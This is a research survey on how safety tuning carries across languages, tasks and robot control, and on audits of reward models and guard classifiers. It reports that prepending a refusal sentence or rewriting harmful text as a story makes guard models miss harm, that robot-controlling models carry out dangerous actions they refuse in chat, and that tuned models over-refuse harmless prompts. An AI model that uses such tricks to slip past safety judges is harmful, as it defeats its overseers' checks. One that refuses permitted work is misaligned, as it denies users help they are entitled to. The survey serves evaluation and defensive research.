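Unusual conversations can be safe. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data, and ran the monitors on them with the same thresholds. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding the perplexity detector raised false alarms to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector raised them to 98.4%. A developer who used the monitor with the Mahalanobis detector would have flagged nearly every Swahili speaker to catch about seven more unfamiliar failures in every hundred.

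A gentler option was to ask an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable and add its uncertainty to the guard model's score. This flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations but raised recall on the seven unfamiliar sets by less than three points.

The false alarms were easy to reduce once the researchers knew about them. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define "familiar" for the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall didn't change. But recall was measured on test sets with no Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the 20 examples made the detector miss more harmful Swahili conversations.

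## Tests that change the language, task or setting of a prompt

Anyone with access to a finished model can test it by changing the form of each prompt in a set, keeping its harmful or harmless content, and comparing the responses to the two versions. This is simpler than keeping a kind of harm out of training, which requires control over the training. A tester might translate a request into Turkish, ask for a summary of it instead of an answer, or give it to a model that controls a robot. Because each altered prompt is paired with its original, the two sets shouldn't differ in subject or severity, and the tester can use significance tests designed for pairs.

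The results of these tests are harder to explain than those of a training experiment. The developer may have trained the model on the altered form, so a good score doesn't show that safety tuning carried over to a new one. Changing the form can also change the content. If a translation turns a threat into a mild complaint, the model may be right to answer it.

### Training in one language, testing in others

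The clearest evidence that transfer can succeed comes from a study that did control the safety tuning. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train multilingual models on 24,576 English comparisons, each pairing a non-toxic continuation of a text with a toxic one. They tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a multilingual relative of RealToxicityPrompts with about 1,000 prompts per language. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

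| Model | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers updated fewer than 2% of their parameters but all of the parameters in the two smallest models. The text also became a little less fluent. When given a homophobic death threat as a prompt, the trained mGPT continued the English and Spanish versions as if quoting the threat in a news report. In the Chinese version, the speaker went on to put the victims on trial, so a continuation can count as less toxic and still be hostile.

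To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and makes certain words more likely. Of the 196,608 neurons, 36 promoted toxic words and were active on English prompts that tend to elicit toxicity. Some of the 36 promoted words on the same theme, such as sex, in several languages. Turning down these 36 neurons without any DPO lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO in English also made them less active in every language, so it seems to reduce toxicity in other languages by suppressing neurons that they share with English.

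Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which have the least text in mGPT's pretraining data of the languages tested. Li and colleagues measured how well the model's internal representation of a sentence could be used to find its English translation. The better this worked for a language, the more toxicity fell, with a correlation of 0.73. A developer could use this check to predict where English training will work poorly. But the languages where toxicity fell most were all Western European and share many words with English, so 17 languages aren't enough to separate the effect of shared representations from that of shared vocabulary or script.

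Training in English doesn't always reduce toxicity. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 300 neutral sentences in a single language. Before training, its average toxicity score across seven languages was 23.1 out of 100. The score fell by 10.4 points after training in Spanish and 9.3 in German, but rose by 2.0 after training in English and 9.6 in Hindi. English training also raised toxicity on English prompts (by 1.4 points), and Hindi training raised it on Hindi prompts (by 12.7), so the main problem is not that improvements failed to transfer to other languages. Toxicity may have risen because neutral sentences alone contain no examples of what to avoid.

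Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, tested whether safety training on a regional variety of English carries over to standard English. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama-3-8B for Southeast Asian languages, on prompts built from online posts in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. After SFT followed by KTO, the share of unsafe Singlish prompts that received toxic responses fell from 50.5% to 8.7%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, toxic responses fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

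The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity for Singlish, but the share of toxic responses fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. The 99% probably comes from the refusal rate, which reached 99.6%. If the model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts and 8.7% of its responses were toxic, nearly all the toxic responses must also have been refusals. In some, the model may have repeated the offensive words it was declining to use, or the classifier may have wrongly labeled them toxic.

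### Refusing requests in other languages

Refusing a harmful request is a different task from continuing a text without toxic words, and it seems to transfer less well. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

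| Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | English, Russian, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Under 0.1% | Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba | 43.9% |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the lowest group, so they weren't refusing at random. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, found a similar drop in refusal rates, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages.

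These results conflict less with the success of English DPO than they appear to. Three of the four languages where DPO was least effective are in the middle group, where refusals fell by only nine points. Li and colleagues had no results for languages like Swahili or Yoruba, because their toxicity classifier, Perspective API, doesn't support those languages.

A model might answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and still doesn't refuse. Aziz and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful prompts in the ten best-resourced languages ($\mu_H$) and over harmless ones ($\mu_N$), and used the difference to score new prompts:

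$$v=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_N\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)^\top v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activity at the last token of prompt $x$, and a high $s(x)$ means that this activity resembles the activity on harmful prompts. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore had usable information about harm in many cases where they failed to refuse. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, often below the level at which the model would refuse.

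Adding some of $v$ to the model's activity restored many, but not all, of the refusals. Aziz and colleagues then built a small classifier that decides when to add $v$ and when to remove it, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. In low-resource languages, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 34 points to 54.5. Much of the failure may therefore be repairable with few examples in each language.

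Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies found much smaller differences between languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili, with people checking the responses. The share of acceptable responses was within about 10–15% of the English result in every language. Both models are larger than the ones Aziz and colleagues used, which may partly explain the smaller differences. Some of the prompts were also harmless, and a model can answer those acceptably without any safeguards, so including them would hide part of any difference on the harmful prompts.

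#### What translation changes

Translating prompts can also make one model refuse fewer harmful requests and another refuse more harmless ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven test sets into 11 languages. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 97.5% in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell less, from 81.5% to 75.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 6.4% to 20.6%, which a test with only harmful prompts would have missed.

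Al Sahili and colleagues checked whether translation had changed the content by having another language model label each prompt as harmful or benign without access to its other versions. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 7.1% benign in Turkish. Even if all of these were translation errors, they would explain only about a quarter of Llama's 28-point drop. Some were probably labelling mistakes, since the new labels differed from the original ones for 11% of the English prompts.

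Refusal rates sometimes rose after translation. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, Llama refused 28.9% in English and 56.7% in Bengali, and Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 60.0%. A disguise often depends on an elaborate story, which may be lost in translation or too hard for a small model to follow in Bengali.

Translated prompts also leave out insults and customs that have no English equivalent. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, and Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, call for tests that go beyond translated English. PolygloToxicityPrompts instead uses 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. These are more realistic, but their content differs between languages, so a lower score in one language might only mean that its prompts were more toxic.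 Dan and colleagues conclude from a wide range of studies that safety transfers unreliably between languages. The experiments above suggest that transfer depends heavily on how much of a language was in the pretraining data, and on whether the task is to avoid toxic words or to refuse.

### Summaries and subject domains

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, changed the task instead of the language. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench (a set of harmful requests) and told five models to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, all from 2023 or 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence of how current models would score, but the problems with the test would arise with any model.

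They report a paired odds ratio for each model, which compares the prompts whose label changed:

$$\text{paired odds ratio}=\frac{\text{prompts flagged as harmful only in the original task}}{\text{prompts flagged as harmful only when summarised}}$$

A ratio below 1 means summarising led to more harmful labels. For Do-Not-Answer and ToxiGen's hateful statements, the ratios ranged from 0.01 to 0.18. A ratio of 0.01 means about 100 prompts were flagged only when summarised for every one flagged only in the original task. Ratios for RealToxicityPrompts' toxic prompts were similar, at 0.03 to 0.26, although Llama 2's flagged rate fell from 5.9% to 3.6%. On HarmBench, summarising led to fewer harmful labels, with ratios of 18 for GPT-3.5 and 39 for Mistral. The ratio of 39 comes from about 156 prompts flagged only in the original task and 4 flagged only when summarised.

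| Test | What counts as harmful | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, summary | Mistral, original | Mistral, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | Not refusing | 8.0% | 62.5% | 25.1% | 59.0% |
| ToxiGen, hateful | Toxic text | 1.5% | 29.0% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | Toxic text | 3.2% | 18.1% | 5.9% | 24.4% |
| HarmBench | Carrying out the request | 39.0% | 25.0% | 89.0% | 13.0% |

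Gugg and colleagues treat the increases as evidence of a blind spot in safety tests. They are partly right, since a tool that summarises messages can repeat abuse that the same model would never write unprompted. But the direction of each result also follows from how the test defines harm. The models were told to capture the core intent of the text without omitting anything, so an accurate summary of a hateful statement will often be hateful. "The user asks how to commit tax fraud" is a harmless summary, but it would be scored as a failure to refuse on Do-Not-Answer. On HarmBench it would be scored as safe, because it doesn't help anyone commit the fraud. One score could therefore rise and the other fall even if the models behaved sensibly on both tests.

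The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts for four subject domains: finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering. The odds ratio here is the overall odds of a harmful label before rewriting divided by the odds afterwards, so a ratio above 1 means fewer harmful labels after rewriting. For Do-Not-Answer, the ratios ranged from 0.70 to 1.07. If 10% of the original responses were harmful, a ratio of 0.70 would mean about 14% were harmful after rewriting. For RealToxicityPrompts, the ratios were significantly above 1 in all four domains. The largest ratio in the text, about 7.2, is for ToxiGen's neutral statements in finance and chemical engineering. By the paper's own definition, this is a decrease in harmful labels, from at most 0.3% for any model to zero, though the paper calls it an increase.

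Individual models' rates can change much more than the five-model average. On HarmBench, Mistral's harmful response rate fell from 89.0% to 15.2% in finance but only to 81.9% in chemical engineering. Llama 2's rate fell from 3.5% to zero in finance and rose to 18.0% in chemical engineering.

Flagged responses may drop after rewriting because the model responded more safely or because the classifier missed harm expressed in technical vocabulary. Gugg and colleagues favour the second explanation, particularly for RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective API scored. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the prompts, the responses and how well the classifier fit them all changed together. GPT-4o may also have softened some prompts when it rewrote them. A second language model rated the rewrites between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5 on average, which is consistent with some loss of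 harmful intent. Having people label a sample of the responses in each domain would show how much of the drop came from the classifier.

### From chat to robot control

Language models can now control robots, but their safety training has mostly taken place in chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five tasks that could be physically dangerous. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated robot arm and saw the scene through cameras, they refused 19% of the time. Six of the models also controlled a real arm and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

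Refusals in the simulation stayed at 18% even when the researchers listed the objects in the prompt, so the models weren't complying just because they couldn't identify the objects in the images. Models that were told in text that they controlled a robot refused 84% of the time when asked for a plan, so the mention of a robot didn't cause the drop, which came when the models had to act.

In the transcripts from the real robot, some models misidentified an object, others named it correctly but didn't account for what might happen, and one identified the object and went ahead with an action it had always refused in text. There were only five tasks, each in a single wording, so the exact rates could easily differ for other tasks. These may not all be failures of safety tuning, since a model that doesn't foresee an accident may simply understand the physical world poorly.

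### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Safety tuning can also transfer too far, so that a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in its training data. This is called over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute it to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. For example, a request for help with making a fake testimonial video includes "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse that request may come to associate those words with refusal too. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

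To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less similar to the original. The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, whose safety behaviour another developer had removed, either on refusals alone or on refusals mixed with ordinary Alpaca instructions. They then measured how often it refused these harmless prompts.

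| Harmless prompt | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With the mixed data, refusals fell as prompts became less similar to the harmful ones, which the explanation predicts. The remedy was to replace about 22,000 Alpaca examples with just 248 of the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test made of harmless prompts that look harmful, the Llama model refused 16.8% before safety tuning, 99.9% after tuning with Alpaca and 59.2% after tuning with the harmless versions. The paper says its method brings refusals below their level before tuning, but this model's refusals stayed above that level on all five harmless test sets.

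The matched prompts also made the model slightly less safe. Harmful requests in SorryBench succeeded 85.7% of the time before tuning, 1.4% with Alpaca and 8.0% with the matched prompts. When Xue and colleagues used less similar harmless prompts instead, with one detail dropped, that rate fell to 3.5%, but refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. The closer the harmless examples are to the harmful ones, the more finely the model has to distinguish between them, and it gets more of the harmful ones wrong. (These figures come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they are approximate.)

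However, resemblance to harmful requests can't explain all the refusals. After tuning with Alpaca, the Llama model also refused 95.8% of the school math problems in GSM8K, which have little in common with requests for help with crimes. The model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything, and part of the benefit of the matched prompts may come from preventing this.

The Singlish experiment supports training on harmless examples from the same source as the unsafe ones. After DPO alone, SEA-Lion refused 69.4% of safe Singlish prompts, because the preferred response in every training comparison was a refusal. After SFT followed by KTO on only unsafe prompts, it refused 30.6% of them. When Lim and colleagues also included safe prompts from the same forums in the KTO training, the rate was 1.0%.

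Harmless examples in one language may not prevent over-refusal in another. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that an older Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates of the models tested.

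## Audits of the reward models, classifiers and judges that score responses

Gugg and colleagues couldn't tell whether their rewritten prompts had made the models safer or the classifier less reliable. An audit of the judge can separate these explanations. The auditor takes responses that people have already labelled and changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the language or writing style. Because the model generates no new responses, any change in the score comes from the judge.

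Judges' errors pull a win rate towards 50% when they are equally likely in both directions. If a model's responses are better than the comparator's on 80% of prompts, the measured win rate would be about 63% with a judge that is 72.3% accurate, and about 59% with one that is 64.4% accurate. Errors that favour certain kinds of response, such as long responses or refusals, can raise or lower a score and change which model ranks higher.

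### Translated summaries

Those two accuracies come from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), an early controlled test of a reward model from OpenAssistant, the project that also supplied Ahrabian and colleagues' judge. The test data were pairs of English summaries, each marked with the summary people preferred. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred summary higher. To create a shift, the researchers machine-translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

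| Original text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so translating both the prompts and the responses removed about a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Translating the responses caused most of the loss.

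Calibration error measures whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. The difference between two scores implies a probability that the higher-scoring summary is the preferred one, and this probability is the judge's confidence. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bands by confidence and calculated

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m\big|$$

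where $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs fall in band $m$, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that band. The error rose from 14.5% to 20.0% when only the summaries were translated, because the reward model became less accurate without becoming equally less confident.

A second test randomly replaced, inserted or deleted words in the summaries. After a few changes, accuracy again fell faster than confidence. After many changes, confidence had fallen to match accuracy, and calibration was excellent, even better than on the original summaries. But the heavily changed summaries were close to nonsense, so good calibration doesn't prove that a judge is useful.

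Changing the prompts had little effect on the reward model's accuracy. Even when the original text consisted entirely of random words, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This suggests that the scores depended largely on the summaries themselves and little on the text they were meant to summarise. A model that is robust to prompt shift for this reason would be a poor choice for judging safety, because the same words can be a harmless answer to one request and a dangerous answer to another.

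They also tried to detect shifted data from the reward model's scores alone, using a quantity that depends on the overall level of the two scores. A translated pair looked more unusual than an English one 77% of the time when both the source text and the summaries were translated, but only 63% of the time when the summaries stayed in English. The weak result is understandable because reward training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores.

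These results cover one reward model, one task and three European languages. The human preferences were also based on the English summaries, and a poor translation might remove whatever made one better. *M-RewardBench* (2024) extended the test to 23 languages and many more reward models, and found significantly worse performance outside English. The models did better on languages with more resources and on better translations, so translation probably causes some of the loss in tests like these.

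### The reward implicit in DPO

A policy trained with DPO can also score responses. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, which is high if training has made the response more probable. Some developers use this reward to label new responses for further rounds of training, so they don't need to train a separate reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both on the same comparisons, using three datasets (including HH-RLHF) and three language models, then tested them on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on the same dataset, but in over 90% of those on other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy on the other datasets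 was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

They then tried to isolate each kind of shift. For response shift, they kept the prompts of a general instruction dataset but collected new responses from Llama 3 models and had GPT-4 compare them. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, though this changes the summaries too. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

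The difference carried over to the models trained with these judges. Lin and colleagues started with a small Gemma model that had a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 after ordinary DPO, then gave it two more rounds of DPO on newly labelled responses. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's labels. The test measured instruction following, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be for safety.

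*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on superficial cues in individual words. The formulas make this plausible, because the implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probability of each exact word, whereas an explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response. Two responses with the same meaning can have similar representations even if they share few words. The paper also gives evidence against another explanation, that the implicit reward performs poorly because a policy has to be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. Swamy and colleagues had used a related idea to explain why online training outperforms offline training.

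More recent models show a similar difference. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models, including an explicit reward model and a DPO policy built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each model had to pick the response whose style suited the user's request. The explicit model chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO policy in 55.4%. Guessing would be correct in 50%, so the DPO policy's margin over chance was less than half the explicit model's.

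### Newer benchmarks for reward models

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons on which the best models exceed 95%. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing them or adding typing errors. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the incorrect one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned to recognise the box.

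Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model in the standard way and another with an added penalty for giving paraphrases different scores.

| RewardBench subset | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
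| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in every subset, and the paper counts this as an improvement in robustness. On safety, however, the standard model was more accurate both before and after the alterations. Its drop was larger only because it started 5.7 points higher, so a developer who chose by the size of the drop would get a worse judge of safety. (For paraphrases alone, the model with the penalty was about two points ahead.)

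*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on newly collected data instead of altered old data. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users, and reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the whole drop, because reward models must also now pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 95% of the time will rank it above all three only about 86% of the time, if its errors are independent.

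Safety was one of the easier subjects. The leading models in the paper chose the correct response for roughly 88% to 97% of the safety prompts, but for well under 70% of the prompts with precise formatting instructions. However, each safety question offers one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score.

*RMGAP* has the opposite limitation, because its safety prompts are all harmless ones that merely look alarming. Zhou and Li also removed responses with standard refusals. The best model's score of 73.2% on this subset therefore measures style matching, and a reward model that couldn't recognise harm might do just as well. Neither benchmark tests whether a reward model gives higher scores to refusals for harmful prompts and to answers for harmless ones.

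Reward models seem to vary in how well they score responses to harmful queries. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared reward models' scores for full compliance, partial compliance and several kinds of refusal. Most of the models changed their scores when the user's motive was malicious, as they should. But on one set of harmful queries, QRM-Gemma ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while other models ranked it lower. A 27-billion-parameter model of the same name, probably the same one, scored 95.8% on the safety questions in Malik and colleagues' benchmark. Users preferred partial compliance to other ways of declining, but the reward models often ranked it last. A language model's score from these reward models could therefore depend on how it declines, even if it reveals nothing dangerous.

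Any fixed benchmark will miss failures its designers didn't think of. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagree most. A more trusted judge settles these cases, and its decisions are used to rank the reward models. This saves a lot of labelling, since cases on which two models agree reveal little about which is better. But the method can't find errors that both models make, and these seem to be common among safety judges.

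### The same content in another style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model evaluators preferred structured responses, such as lists, in 89.5% of its comparisons, and wordy ones in 60.1%. Preference training can easily make responses longer or more structured, so judges might prefer a tuned model more often even if its answers are no better.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style also affects judgments of harm. They took 100 responses that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges labelled them too. Their error rates imply that they flagged the following shares of the responses as harmful,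 when the correct share was 50%:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

If one model had written the plain responses and another had written the stories, HarmBench's classifier would make the second model look 16 points safer, and Llama Guard 3 would make it look four points less safe. A reader who saw only one of these scores could not tell that it was wrong.

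The classifier missed 12% of the harmful originals but 36% of the harmful stories. Its overall accuracy fell less, from 83% to 75%, because its false alarms on harmless responses also fell, from 22% to 14%. A developer who cares mainly about missed harm would want the two error rates reported separately. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, and the smaller differences in the table mean little. The classifier's 24-point rise in missed harm and ShieldGemma's 20-point rise are harder to attribute to chance.

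### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

Refusal is the main style that safety tuning teaches a model. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines what guard models learn from refusals. The problem here comes from a pattern in the training data, whereas the guard models trained on restricted data failed on kinds of harm missing from their training.

The public training set WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. About half (10,651) are refusals, all labelled harmless. In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. This pattern arises because developers use a cautious model to write the safe responses and an unrestricted model to write the harmful ones. A guard model trained on these data can learn that an apology or a refusal phrase makes a response safe, whatever comes after it.

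To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the beginning of 282 responses that people had labelled harmful. They tried three such sentences and counted the responses for which at least one changed the guard model's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that weren't refusals.

| Guard model | Training data | Changed by a refusal sentence | Changed by a control sentence |
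|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful responses before the change, but only about 30% with the most effective sentence added. The last two guard models were hardly affected, and their training data differ in a relevant way. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that explain a danger or offer different help, so its safe responses don't all sound alike. Five guard models are too few to prove that the data caused the difference, but WildGuard's result for the control sentences rules out the possibility that adding any sentence at all would lower its detection rate.

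Some guard models also report whether a response is a refusal, and this label often stayed the same when the harmfulness verdict changed. When a refusal sentence made the larger Qwen3Guard model call a harmful response harmless, the refusal label changed in only 19% of cases, compared with 62% for WildGuard. So Qwen3Guard usually still labelled the response as complying with the request but called it harmless.

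This shortcut could bias comparisons between a model before and after safety tuning. If a tuned model apologizes and then complies, a guard model may count the response as safe, while counting the untuned model's plain compliance as harmful. The tuning would then appear to work better than it did. The size of this bias depends on how often real responses mix refusal with harm, which the experiment doesn't measure because the researchers added the refusals themselves. The tiny share of harmful refusals in the two training sets suggests that such responses may be rare, but those sets come from models chosen to refuse or comply cleanly.

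Feng, Zang and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by finding and suppressing a few components in each guard model that were associated with the shortcut. Averaged over seven guard models, the share of verdicts changed by a refusal sentence fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The models remained about as good as before at recognising harm and genuine refusals.

### A coin flip, but on which responses?

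*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most alarming audit, compared the verdicts of four safety judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels for four language models' responses to harmful requests. Many of the requests were in forms designed to get around safeguards. The judges' average accuracy was only a little better than chance, and the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Eiras and colleagues had measured accuracies of 83% for HarmBench's classifier and 92% for Llama Guard 3.

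Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the responses. Most of the models' responses were obviously safe, and labelling every response would have cost too much. So the researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to label only the responses it had flagged as harmful. They then measured accuracy on 2,746 of these, half of which people had labelled harmful and half harmless.

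Testing a judge only on responses that a screening judge has flagged can make it look less accurate than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The screening judge flags 90 of these and 90 harmless ones, so it classifies 90% of all the responses correctly. A second judge that makes exactly the same decisions is also 90% accurate overall. But if the labelled set contains only the 180 flagged responses, the second judge calls all of them harmful and is right about half, so its measured accuracy is 50%.

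An exact copy of the screening judge would score 50% on such a set, however accurate it was overall, and a judge that made similar decisions would score close to that. The near-chance figure therefore shows that the four judges were poor at correcting StrongREJECT's false alarms, but their accuracy over all responses could be much higher.

The researchers also checked whether a different threshold for calling a response harmful would help. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%), depending on the form of the prompts, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain the errors. But this measure covers the same flagged responses, and screening had already removed the clear refusals, which are the easiest to tell apart from harmful text.

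People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful (22%), so most of the flags were false alarms. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) An unusually strict definition of harm can't explain the low figure, because people counted even partial compliance as harmful and didn't require the information to be correct. The share of false alarms depends on the mix of models and prompts in the sample, so it might be larger or smaller in another test.

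False alarms matter most in tests that sample many responses to each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them. If every response is harmless but the judge wrongly flags 1% of them, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 25 responses for about 22% of prompts. In one of the paper's comparisons, the jailbreak with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They couldn't make a similar correction for missed harm, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe. When Kumar and colleagues checked the labels GPT-4o-mini gave as a judge, most of its errors were missed harm.

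Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the selected responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. How the responses were selected affects both figures, but a difference like this could bias a comparison between the two models even with the same prompts and judge.

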